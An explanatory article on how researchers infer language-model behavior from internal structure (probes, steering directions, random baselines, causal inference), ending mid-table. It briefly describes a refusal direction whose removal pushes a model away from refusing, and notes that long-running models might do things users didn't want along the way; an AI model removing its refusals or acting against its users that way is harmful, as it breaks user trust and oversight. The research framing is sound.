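# Inferring an AI model's behavior from its structure, and how such claims are tested

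## What it means to credit a behavior to a structure

A structural explanation of an AI model's behavior credits the behavior to some feature of how the model works inside. For example, a researcher might examine the numbers a chatbot computed while refusing to help with a burglary, and identify one pattern in them as the reason it refused. Most explanations of this kind come from interpretability, the field that studies what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. People outside the field also give them when they argue that a certain design makes a model safe, easy to steer or unreliable.

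Tests of behavior only cover the inputs that someone thought to try. Two models can give identical answers on a test while computing them in different ways, one of which fails when the inputs change. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives this as one of the main reasons for looking inside a model. It also notes that many researchers have assumed that understanding a model's internals makes it safer, and that this assumption remains largely untested.

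### Structures and traits

A structural feature is any property of a model's architecture, weights or internal activity that a person could describe without observing the model's outputs. A behavioral trait is a stable tendency in those outputs, such as refusing harmful requests or giving varying answers to the same question. Structural features must be describable without observing outputs because explanations based on them could otherwise be circular. For example, if "the refusal module" just means whatever makes the model refuse, crediting refusals to it doesn't explain them.

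Most of the structural features researchers argue about belong to transformers, the architecture behind nearly all current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, has 26 layers and uses 2,304 numbers per token.

The list of numbers at each token position, as it stands at a given point in the stack, is the residual stream. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) compares it to an information highway. Each layer adds to it twice. First the layer's attention heads move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones. Then a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, transforms the numbers at each position separately. So, leaving out some rescaling:

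stream after a layer = stream before it + attention output + MLP output

Applied to every layer in turn, this makes the final stream the sum of the original token's numbers and everything the heads and MLPs have added. Each component has its own term in the sum, but a later head computes its term from a stream that already contains the earlier ones, so removing an early term changes the later ones too. A behavior therefore can't be credited to one component just because that component has its own term.

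Weights are the numbers set during training, and they stay the same whatever the user types. Activations are the numbers the network computes while it processes a particular input. A direction in activation space is a fixed list of numbers, one for each activation. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives a single number for how far the activations point in that direction.

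A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict a property, such as the sentiment of a text, from a model's activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that represents activations as combinations of a few components from a very large set. Researchers hope that each component stands for something a person can name. A mixture of experts is an architecture in which each token passes through only a few of many parallel subnetworks.

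At the level of architecture, someone who sees a mixture-of-experts model give varying answers might attribute them to the way it sends tokens to different experts. At the level of weights, researchers have credited a model's ability to complete "Paris is located in" to the MLP weights of particular layers. At the level of single components, researchers credit induction heads with a model's ability to continue repeated patterns. An induction head is an attention head that, when a token occurs for the second time, brings forward whatever followed it the first time. For directions, the best-known case is refusal. Researchers found a direction in the residual stream that pushes a model towards refusing when they add it and away from refusing when they remove it. Barez and colleagues caution that this direction may not be the only or the complete way a model encodes refusal.

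Calling something a structural feature, as defined above, makes no causal claim, but interpretability researchers often use "feature" in a stronger sense. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in the activations that predicts a concept and is causally relevant to it, so calling something a feature in their sense includes a claim about cause. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, more cautiously treats features as hypotheses about the variables a model uses.

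### The argument in four steps

Most structural explanations follow the same route. For refusal it goes like this:

1. Someone observes a structure. The activations for harmful prompts and for harmless prompts lie apart, with a direction running from one group to the other.
2. They find the structure alongside a behavior. When the activations lie far along that direction, the model tends to refuse.
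3. They say that the structure causes the behavior.
4. They extend the claim to inputs nobody has tested, such as new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals), or to other models.

Even the observation is less certain than it looks, because the parts researchers find in a model depend partly on their tool, including the size of the sparse autoencoder they choose to train. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) describes an experiment with sparse autoencoders of different sizes on the same model, in which about a third of the parts in a larger one were missing from a smaller one.

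To call a structure found alongside a behavior its cause, a researcher must show that the model uses the structure to produce the behavior. Activations can carry information that plays no role in the output. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite language models whose activations carry linguistic properties that their training task never required. A causal claim that holds on the prompts in an experiment may also fail beyond them, since an intervention that steers one model on one task may do nothing on another model or task.

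A single verb can cover several of these steps. Saying that a layer "encodes" refusal may mean only that a probe can detect refusal from the layer's activity, or it may mean that this activity causes the model to refuse. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) surveyed published claims and found that about half can be read as saying more than their evidence supports.

### Seeing, doing and imagining

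The computer scientist Judea Pearl worked out how causing something differs from merely occurring alongside it. In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), he sorts questions into three levels and argues that no amount of evidence from a lower level can answer a question at a higher one.

The quantity at the level of association is P(y | x), the probability of y given that we see x. At the level of intervention, it is P(y | do(x)), the probability of y given that we set x ourselves. At the counterfactual level, it is P(yₓ | x′, y′), the probability that y would have occurred under x in a single case where x′ and y′ in fact occurred.

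People who have just taken an aspirin are more likely than other people to have a headache, so seeing someone take one is evidence of a headache. But if you give out aspirin at random, the people who get it have fewer headaches than the people who don't. The two correlations are opposite because people who choose to take aspirin usually do so because they have a headache. You can't tell from either one whether aspirin ended your headache this morning, since it might have gone away anyway.

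Joshi and colleagues carry the scheme over to models by writing h for an internal representation and y for the output. P(y | h) is then how often the model refuses on prompts that happen to produce h. P(y | do(h)) is how often it refuses when a researcher overwrites the representation with h and lets the rest of the computation run. Written out over prompts x, the difference is plain:

P(y | h) = Σₓ P(y | x) · P(x | h)

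P(y | do(h)) = Σₓ P(y | x, do(h)) · P(x)

The first line averages only over prompts that naturally produce h, and these differ from other prompts in many ways besides h. The prompt is like the headache in the aspirin example, because it sets h and also affects the output by other routes. The second line keeps the ordinary mix of prompts and changes only h. But it still contains P(x), so the result depends on the mix of prompts in the experiment and could differ for another mix.

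The aspirin pattern occurs in language models. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) took one attention head at a time and computed a direction by averaging its activations over answers that show a trait, such as wealth-seeking, and subtracting the average over answers that do not. They scored how well the direction detects the trait by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random example with the trait above a random example without it (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). One direction in Qwen 2.5 14B reached 0.97 for wealth-seeking, but adding it to the head's output made the model's answers less wealth-seeking, and adding more of it reduced the trait further.

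Torop and colleagues collected 45 such inverted directions across three models and five traits. Because they searched specifically for inversions, the count shows that inversions exist but is little evidence of how common they are. A better hint comes from a standard steering method that picks heads by how well they detect a trait and pushes them all the same way. Flipping the sign on the heads that looked inverted improved the method in 27 of 30 experiments.

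For refusal, Joshi and colleagues spell out what evidence at each level allows a researcher to say:

| Level | What the evidence licenses | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Association | A probe can read refusal off this layer | Whether this layer computes refusal |
| Intervention | Changing the activations here changes refusal on the tested prompts | Whether this is the refusal mechanism; whether the effect holds for new jailbreaks |
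| Counterfactual | On this one run, a given change would have made the model refuse | Whether the same goes for any other input |

The comparison with medicine is a little less exact at the counterfactual level. Nobody can rerun this morning without the aspirin, but anyone with access to a model's weights can rerun the same prompt with the same random seed and a single activation changed. Joshi and colleagues still place most such experiments at the level of intervention, because a true counterfactual needs an account of what else would have stayed the same. Their example is a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Suppose a researcher overwrites the activations at layer 5 with those from "The Colosseum is in", and the output becomes "Rome". The rerun seems to show what that overwrite does to that prompt, but not what the model would have written if it had placed the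 tower in a different city and nothing else had changed, since the overwrite also brought in everything else that layer 5 carried about the Colosseum.

### Prediction, effect, mechanism and control

Saying that a structure "explains" a behavior can mean that the structure predicts the behavior, that changing the structure changes the behavior, that the structure is the mechanism behind the behavior, or that people can use the structure to control the model. These claims are easy to confuse, partly because they are sometimes true together.

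*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the same direction both predicts and controls a behavior. When asked for data in JSON format, Gemma 2 2B always wrapped its answer in code-block markers. One direction separated wrapped answers from clean ones, and adding it at layers 20 to 25 removed the markers on every test query. None of 100 random directions had any effect.

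They then asked the same model about things that don't exist, such as the capital of Norlandia, and it often made up an answer. From layer 5 onward, a probe distinguished invented names from real ones with an AUC of 1.000, but this did not give them a reliable way to stop the made-up answers. When they added the direction that separates the two groups of activations, the model refused less often and made up more answers. With another detecting direction, which they built by hand from the model's output vocabulary, made-up answers fell only from about 70% to about 40%.

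Control can also work when prediction fails. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) covers 12 tasks and six models. It reports cases where adding a vector steered a model to the right output, even though a standard tool for reading answers off activations could not find that output at any layer. A researcher who tried steering only after finding a readable structure would have missed these cases.

The mechanism is the most demanding of the four. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) says that many interpretability methods aim to find the causal chain that turns an input into a behavior. An intervention that changes the behavior shows that something between the input and the behavior matters. Lin and Liu distinguish what changed under an intervention from why that change singles out this mechanism. Answering the second question requires its own assumptions, for instance that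 the intervention did not set off some other pathway.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference with songbirds. Suddenly silencing one brain region in a zebra finch disrupts its song immediately, but birds with permanent damage to that region lose their song only temporarily. The sudden silencing also disturbs circuits downstream, so the immediate effect exaggerates what the region itself does. Removing a component can also understate its role. If a second component compensates for the loss of the first, the behavior doesn't change, even though the first may have been producing it until then. Mueller draws on the philosopher David Lewis, who held that an event can be a cause even if the outcome would have happened without it, as long as a chain of causes links the two.

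Knowing where a behavior arises may not help with controlling it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) took 652 facts that the language model GPT-J completes correctly. They scrambled the subject of each sentence and checked at which layers restoring the original activations best recovered the right answer. Then they edited the MLP weights at various layers to make the model give a false answer instead. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in how well the edits worked, and adding the traced location of the fact raised this to 94.8%. Average edit scores were above 96% at every layer they tried except the last, so there was little variation for location to explain. But they also designed a version of the editing task to match the tracing as closely as possible, and always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than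 following the trace.

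## What a correlation between structure and behavior can show

Suppose models with some internal feature refuse harmful requests more often than models without it. The feature may be causing the refusals, but the training data could also have produced both. Training could have left the feature as a by-product that the models never use. Or the feature could be a response to the behavior, perhaps one that works against it. And if the researchers checked thousands of features, one was likely to match the behavior by chance. Collecting more data of the same kind makes a chance match less likely, but doesn't rule out the other explanations.

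### A common cause

Suppose there are two families of 100 models each, and the models in a family share a base model and most of their training data. In family A, 90 models are safe and 80 have the feature. In family B, 30 are safe and 20 have the feature. The feature has no effect on safety, so within each family, models with it are exactly as likely to be safe as models without it.

| | Safe, with the feature | Safe, without the feature |
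| --- | --- | --- |
| Family A | 72 of 80 (90%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
| Family B | 6 of 20 (30%) | 24 of 80 (30%) |
| Both together | 78 of 100 (78%) | 42 of 100 (42%) |

Someone who doesn't know about the families sees that 78% of the models with the feature are safe, against 42% of the others. A standard significance test shows that a gap this large would arise by chance less than once in a million tries. The gap comes from the difference between the families rather than from chance, because 80 of the 100 models with the feature belong to the safer family, and only 20 of the 100 without it do.

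In Pearl's notation, seeing the feature and installing it give different answers:

P(safe | feature) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.78

P(safe | do(feature)) = 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.60

The first line uses the mix of families among models with the feature, and the second uses the overall mix. Removing the feature from every model also gives 0.60, so the feature has no effect. It can still help someone guess whether a model from this pool is safe if they don't know the model's family, but it wouldn't help in a pool drawn only from family A.

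Comparing models within each family fixes the problem in this example only because we know the families. Real models can share datasets, developers and training recipes that outsiders don't know about. The significance test also treats the 200 models as independent evidence. If the models in each family are all light modifications of a single base model, the sample is closer to two models than to 200. It's also possible to control for too much. If a feature makes models safer by making them more cautious, comparing only equally cautious models would hide its effect.

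### Structures that respond to a behavior

Buildings with running sprinklers are more likely to be on fire than other buildings, but the sprinklers are putting the fires out. Similarly, if a company adds an extra filter to its least reliable models, those models may produce more harmful outputs than its other models, even if every filter helps.

Something similar could happen inside a network. Hu and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers removed attention heads and later components partly compensated, by an amount that varied from input to input. Someone who saw only the damaged model might find those later components contributing most where the original computation was failing, and conclude that they cause the failures. Torop and colleagues found inverted directions, which detect a trait but reduce it when added. This would also make sense if the heads were counteracting the trait,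 but the experiment doesn't show that they are.

A cause can also be uncorrelated with its effect when it compensates for something else. A furnace with a good thermostat burns the most fuel on the coldest days and keeps the house at the same temperature all winter. Fuel use and indoor temperature are then uncorrelated, even though the furnace heats the house. So the lack of a correlation between a structure and a behavior doesn't prove that the structure has no effect on it.

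### Luck in a large search

A test at the usual 0.05 level gives a false positive 5% of the time when there is nothing to find. Language models make it easy to run thousands of such tests. Gemma 2 2B has 59,904 numbers to check at a single token position, counting all its layers. If none of them were related to the behavior, about 3,000 would still look significant.

A well-known neuroscience experiment shows how running many tests can produce correlations by chance. In *Neural correlates of interspecies perspective taking in the post-mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues (2009) put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. A typical scan divides the brain into about 130,000 small volumes, and an analysis that didn't correct for the number of volumes tested found some that seemed to respond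 to the photographs. Science News reported in *Trawling the brain* that no active regions remained after the researchers applied a statistical check against chance findings.

The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests. For 10,000 tests, 0.05 becomes 0.000005, which keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5%. This only works if researchers count all their tests. If they tried six layers, three sets of prompts and two kinds of probe and reported only the best combination, they ran many more tests than the paper shows. A safer approach is to choose the feature on one set of prompts or models and test it on another. But the useless feature in the two-family example would still pass that test if the new models came from the same two families.

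### Information that a model carries but doesn't use

Networks also pick up information that their task doesn't call for. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to read two sentences and decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it, or neither. For one version of the task, they kept only pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help a network choose its answer. They then trained a probe to tell past from present tense using the network's representations of other sentences. For one network, the probe was right 82.8% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When they trained the same network on an equally large sample of ordinary pairs, the probe scored 82.9%.

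Much of this information came from the word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words at the input, which Ravichander and colleagues had taken from an earlier model. When they started with random embeddings instead and trained on the full dataset, probe accuracy for this network fell from 82.5% to 61.4%. That is still above chance, but the task doesn't seem to be the reason, since the past-tense and ordinary versions again gave similar results with random embeddings (63.1% and 63.8%).

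They also built an artificial task in which the network had to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c", which was irrelevant to the answer, at random into half of the strings. A probe could still detect the "c" well above chance, though less accurately in smaller networks. So a large network may carry irrelevant information partly because it has spare capacity. These networks were older and simpler than transformers, but there is similar evidence from a transformer.

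In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) erased a property from the activations of BERT, an early transformer that predicts words from their context, and checked whether BERT still predicted words correctly. To erase a property, they trained a linear probe to detect it, removed the directions the probe relied on, and trained a new probe on what was left. They repeated this until no probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common answer. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Before they removed anything, BERT got about 94% of words right.

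| Property erased | Probe accuracy before erasing | Directions removed | Words right after erasing | Words right after random removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |
| Names of people, places, etc. | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Part of speech (fine) | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
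| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

The probes could find phrase boundaries fairly well, but erasing those boundaries didn't hurt word prediction at all. Parts of speech were only slightly easier to detect, yet erasing them did a lot of damage. Grammatical relations were the hardest to detect, and erasing them hurt word prediction the most. Most of that harm probably didn't come from losing grammatical information, because removing a random 738 of BERT's 768 directions at this point was nearly as harmful.

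Across the six properties, Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between how well a probe detects a property and how much erasing it matters (magnitude about 0.09, p = 0.87). With only six properties, the two rankings would have to match almost perfectly to count as significant, so I wouldn't rely on that number, and the phrase boundaries are better evidence.

 

The result about phrase boundaries also has limits. Elazar and colleagues erased information about the boundaries just before BERT's final prediction, so an earlier layer may already have used it. And when they hid the word that BERT had to predict, erasing information about where phrases end lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%. Erasing random directions lowered it only to 57.3%. A finding that a model doesn't use some information therefore applies only to the task and the place in the model that were tested. The method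 also removes only what a linear probe can find.

### The dispute over attention weights

Before most of this work, researchers argued about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. These weights determine how much each word contributes when a network combines the words of a text, and people often displayed them as heatmaps to show why a model gave its answer.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether attention weights show which words matter to a prediction. They used networks that read a text in both directions and then combined the words with a single attention layer. Weights that show importance should agree with other measures of it, such as how sensitive the output is to each word. The average rank correlation with that sensitivity was only 0.37 on film reviews, where 1 is perfect agreement, and about 0.1 on newsgroup posts. Changing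 the weights should also change the prediction, but often it didn't. For one negative review, the network put a lot of weight on "waste", but Jain and Wallace found other weights that favored "was" and left the prediction practically unchanged.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlations but not the argument from alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had chosen these weights separately for each text, whereas a trained network uses the same parameters to compute the weights for every text. The network reduces each film review, which averages 179 tokens in this dataset, to a single score, so it's unsurprising that many sets of weights give the same score. A second possible explanation also doesn't make the first one wrong.

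They then gave the weights to a simpler network that processed each word separately. On film reviews, it scored 0.905 (out of 1) with the original network's weights and 0.863 with equal weights. It scored only 0.700 with weights from a network that they had trained to make similar predictions while attending to words differently. The original weights therefore held information about which words matter. On one of the four tasks, though, the alternative weights worked just as well, and on two news datasets the original network hardly needed attention.

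The two sides partly disagreed about what an explanation is. Jain and Wallace wanted to know why a network made a particular prediction, while Wiegreffe and Pinter thought that attention could offer one explanation among several. Neither set of results supports inferring the cause of a prediction directly from a heatmap. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) gives a more recent reason for caution. It examined a language model told not to use a certain word. In the cases where the model's tendency to use the word was strongest, the mention of the word in the instruction got 1.1% of the attention when the model failed and 1.2% when it succeeded. "Do not" got 0.6% either way. These are averages over many attention heads, so they could hide a difference in a single head.

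### Networks that have learned nothing

Researchers can check an interpretability method by running it on a network with random weights. Such a network hasn't learned anything, so whatever the method finds there must come from the architecture, the input text or the method itself.

Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, turn this into a statistical test. They score a finding on the trained network, rerun the whole analysis on B randomized copies, and compute

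p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well) / (B + 1)

With 100 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. Twenty copies are enough to get below 0.05.

They tried this on BERT with probes for whether a film review is positive or negative. The probe did much better than guessing at every layer, but they could not distinguish it statistically from probes on 100 randomized copies at any layer. This can happen because a random network still turns the same word into similar numbers each time, so a probe can learn which numbers go with words like "awful". When they probed for parts of speech, only the probes on BERT's middle layers beat those on the randomized copies.

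In a third experiment, they tried to predict the locations of places from the activations of a small language model, Pythia-160M. The trained word embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through randomized layers reduced this to about 38% by the last layer, while the trained layers raised it slightly. So the trained layers contributed something, but a researcher who compared them only with guessing would have greatly overestimated their contribution.

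Sparse autoencoders have a similar problem. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomized versions of the same models. For some versions, they replaced the weights with random numbers of the same average and spread, either keeping the trained word embeddings or randomizing those too. Another version was the model before training. As a control, they fed the trained model new random numbers for every token, so a repeated word had a different input each time.

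The test used 100 randomly chosen components from each autoencoder. A language model wrote a description of the text that activated each component, then used the description to judge whether highlighted words in other examples activated that component. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomized versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. In the smallest models, the randomized versions scored lower than the trained ones.

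The components did differ. In randomized models they mostly responded to one or a few specific tokens at every depth, while in trained models they responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect of more abstract features. The usual scores didn't reflect this difference, because a description like "active on this one word" is easy to get right. Heap and colleagues claim that a high average score isn't enough to show that autoencoders find something of interest in trained models, not that autoencoders find nothing.

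The scores may be good because language is already sparse, meaning that any passage involves only a few of the many things people write about. Suppose an input x is a combination Dz, where D is a fixed matrix and only a few entries of z are large. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which is still a combination of the same few entries. An autoencoder can then recover those entries even though the network has learned nothing. In small experiments, Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks make their inputs sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more.

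### What a random baseline rules out

If a result is stronger in the trained model than in randomized copies of it, then the architecture, the text and the method can't easily account for it on their own, and training must have contributed something. But training also produces by-products that the model doesn't need. The tense information that Ravichander and colleagues found came largely from trained embeddings, so it could exceed what a fully random network contains even though it was useless for the task. The comparison doesn't rule out common causes either. In the two-family example, training alone could have produced the useless feature.

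A finding that fails to beat the baseline may still be true. Méloux and colleagues warn against concluding that BERT's outer layers lack information about parts of speech, since much of that information is already in the embeddings. A random network would also have passed it along, but the model may well use it.

The choice of baseline also determines what the comparison tests. Randomizing everything tests whether training contributed at all, while keeping the trained embeddings and randomizing the rest tests whether the later layers add to them. Researchers can also randomize a single block of layers, shuffle the labels or use a partly trained model. Méloux and colleagues call correcting for dead salmon "a low bar", because several incompatible explanations can pass. They give the example of a tiny model that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two components, A and B, and outputs 1 if either of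 them is 1. Either component alone reproduces the model's behavior perfectly, so you have to intervene on them separately to find out that both matter. If the input is 0 and you set only A to 1, the output becomes 1, which can't happen if B is the whole explanation. Setting only B to 1 rules out A as the whole explanation in the same way.

### From information to a component's role

Hu and colleagues set out what a researcher still has to show after finding information in a model, beginning with evidence that later computations use it. They cite a study of human vision in which researchers could detect an object's category from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicted how people categorized the object.

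Even if a component affects the behavior, it may not do what its discoverer thinks. Removing a head could stop a model from refusing because the head recognizes harmful requests, carries that recognition to a later layer, or is needed for something else that its absence disrupts. Hu and colleagues recommend stating in advance what operation the component is thought to perform, which later quantities an intervention should change and how, and which should stay much the same. For example, if the head recognizes harm, removing it should also erase the signs of recognition in later layers. If it only acts on a judgment made elsewhere, those signs could remain while the refusals disappear.

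How components work together is a further question. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on a region of the mouse brain that is active while the animal prepares a movement. When researchers briefly silenced this region in one hemisphere, activity there was disrupted but quickly recovered. When they silenced it in both hemispheres, the activity didn't recover before the animal had to move. Either side could apparently maintain the plan for the movement and restore it in the other.

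## Claims that an architecture explains a behavior

Two AI models rarely differ in only one way. A company that switches to a mixture of experts will probably also change the model's size, its training data and the software that runs it. If the new model gives less consistent answers, any of these changes could be the reason. To find out whether the architecture is responsible, researchers have to change only the architecture, keep the data and the computing budget the same, and compare how the resulting models behave. They should also match the random seeds, which set a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. Runs of the same design with different seeds also differ a little, so the comparison should be repeated with several seeds.

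Tests like this sometimes show that an improvement was credited to the wrong part of a design. An architecture called Switch Heads uses a gate, a learned multiplier, to choose among several experts inside the attention layer. In *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) cut the number of experts to one, which left the gate nothing to choose between. Much of the improvement remained, so the gate had been helping apart from its role in choosing experts.

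They then added gates to ordinary attention. Gates add parameters, and bigger models tend to do better, so they also trained models with extra parameters added in other ways. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. In a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, a gate with 201 million extra parameters lowered perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76. Using the same number of extra parameters for more attention heads lowered it only to 5.95. A much smaller gate, with 1.6 million parameters, lowered it to 5.79.

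Comparing two architectures with all other settings the same can also mislead. In a smaller model, the gate lowered perplexity from 7.42 to 7.29 at a learning rate (the size of the training steps) that suited the ordinary model. At twice that rate, the ordinary model trained badly and reached a perplexity of 9.20, against 7.33 with the gate. Someone who ran only the second comparison would have greatly overestimated how much the gate improves on a well-tuned model.

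### Varying answers at temperature zero

A language model gives a probability for every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice. Commercial models often give different answers to identical requests even at temperature zero, when the software always takes the most probable token and the answers should be the same.

In 2023, the blogger 152334H argued in *Non-determinism in GPT-4 is caused by Sparse MoE* that GPT-4's design made its answers to the same prompt vary. OpenAI hadn't published the design, but many people believed it was a mixture of experts. Servers process many users' requests together in batches. In some mixture-of-experts models, each expert accepts only a limited number of tokens per batch, and the rest go to another expert or skip the layer. Other users' tokens can take places that yours would have had, so your answer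 can depend on who else is using the server. The post also reported that GPT-4's answers varied more than those of older OpenAI models, but GPT-4 differed from those models in many other ways, which could also explain the result.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) gives a different explanation, which starts with rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because rounding removes the 0.1, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

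The order in which a graphics processor adds numbers affects how the sum is rounded, and that order depends on the size of the batch. The programs that carry out each operation, called kernels, split long sums differently for small and large batches to keep all the processor's cores busy. Batch size depends on how many people are using the server, which no single user can see or control. Many engineers already suspected rounding, but they thought the order varied because the cores finish at unpredictable times. Thinking Machines Lab found evidence against that explanation when it repeated one matrix multiplication 1,000 times and got exactly the same result every time.

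To test this, they sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to a Qwen3 mixture-of-experts model with 235 billion parameters. They got 80 different answers, and the most common came up 78 times. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". When they switched to kernels that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

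The model still had its experts in the second run, so a mixture of experts isn't enough to make answers vary, nor is it necessary. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports tests of Qwen3-8B, which has no experts. With ordinary kernels, 50 trials of a single prompt gave three or four different outputs, and some tests with longer shared texts gave more than ten. With the new kernels, every test gave only one distinct output.

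The 2023 post was right that the other requests in a batch can change your answer, and it may also have been right about GPT-4. Thinking Machines Lab tested a different model on different software and didn't discuss how tokens get to experts. If that software didn't limit how many tokens an expert could take, tokens couldn't have competed for places there. GPT-4 could have had both problems, and they could have made each other worse, since a tiny rounding difference might send a token to a different expert. To separate the two, OpenAI would have to run GPT-4 with and without the limit, and with both kinds of kernel. Outsiders can't, because they don't have the weights or the serving software.

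### Does writing token by token make errors pile up?

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, has drawn a much broader conclusion from architecture. In talks from 2023 on, he argued that models that write one token at a time can't be made reliably factual or controllable. Each token has some chance e of taking the answer outside the set of acceptable answers. If that chance is the same for every token and the model can never get back, an answer of n tokens is acceptable with probability

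P(acceptable) = (1 − e)ⁿ

For e = 0.01, this gives 0.37 for a 100-token answer and 0.00004 for a 1,000-token answer. LeCun concluded that only a major redesign could solve the problem.

The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on the assumptions. Suppose a model never goes wrong on half of all questions and goes wrong with probability 0.02 per token on the other half. The average error rate per token is still 0.01, but the model gets about half of its 1,000-token answers right, rather than 1 in 23,000. Errors probably do cluster like this, since some questions are much harder than others and many tokens only finish a word or a stock phrase.

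Counting every unusual token as an error would also overestimate e. For example, both versions of the Qwen3 answer were still correct after they diverged, because Feynman was born in Queens, which is part of New York City.

The assumption that errors are permanent matters even more. Suppose a model that has gone wrong gets back on track with probability r at each token. In the long run, it is on track a fraction r / (r + e) of the time. With e = 0.01 and r = 0.1, that is about 91%, however long the text gets. Models that reason before answering can discard a bad idea, and a model writing software can run tests and fix what fails. LeCun's formula fits better when a model can't undo an action, such as sending an email. And if a mistake in the text makes further mistakes more likely, the output could go wrong faster than the formula predicts.

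Gregor Bachmann and Vaishnavh Nagarajan made a different objection in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (2024). The formula assumes that training has produced a model that is nearly right at each token, and they argued that training can fail to do this. They designed a simple planning task that both a transformer and Mamba, a quite different architecture, failed to learn. Training the models to predict several tokens in advance seemed to help. These results suggest that the problem was the training method rather than anything specific to transformers.

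By 2026, models that write token by token often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. If a model writes 100,000 tokens during such a task and succeeds half the time, the formula implies e is about 0.000007. Either permanent errors are extremely rare, or the models recover from most of their errors. In both cases, the argument is no longer a reason to expect failure at these lengths. Such models could still be hard to control, since a model can finish a long task and do something along the way that its user didn't want.

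LeCun still considers language models a dead end on the path to human-level intelligence. He left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded a company to develop world models, which predict the consequences of possible actions so that a system can plan before it acts. He expects such systems to be easier to control because they would search for actions that satisfy built-in constraints. Researchers could test this claim about architecture by training both kinds of system with the same data and compute, then measuring how often each breaks its constraints as tasks get longer.

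### Attention sinks and massive activations

The attention weights of a head add up to 1, so a head must attend to something. In many language models, heads put most of their attention on the first token, whatever that token is. Researchers call this an attention sink. In an ordinary model that Qiu and colleagues trained, the first token received 46.7% of all attention on average, and 83% in one layer.

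The same tokens often have massive activations, a few numbers that are far larger than all the others. In *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave short sentences to LLaMA2-7B and found at most four massive activations among about 40,000 activations in a middle layer. The largest was more than 10,000 times the median. They always appeared at the same two places in a token's list of activations, and only for the first token and the first period or line break.

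Some researchers think a sink gives a head somewhere to put its attention when the head has nothing to add. Others think sinks stop the model from blending its tokens together too much, or make some heads focus on nearby words. Sun, Chen and colleagues think massive activations act as constants, which a model uses in the same way for every input.

They tested this by changing the four massive activations in LLaMA2-7B at the layer where they first appear. Setting them to zero cut average accuracy on five question-answering tests from 68.95% to 36.75%, and the model could no longer predict text at all. Setting four activations of typical size to zero did no harm. Replacing each massive activation with its average over many texts left accuracy almost unchanged, at 68.94%. So the model depends on these activations being large, but their small variations from text to text hardly matter.

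In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models need massive activations by training models with 7 billion parameters from scratch and changing one part of the design at a time. They focused on normalization, the step that rescales activations to a standard size before each block of a layer.

| Design | Perplexity | Sink ratio (how widespread sinks are) | Largest activation |
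| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Extra normalization after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, but normalizing only queries and keys before attention | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
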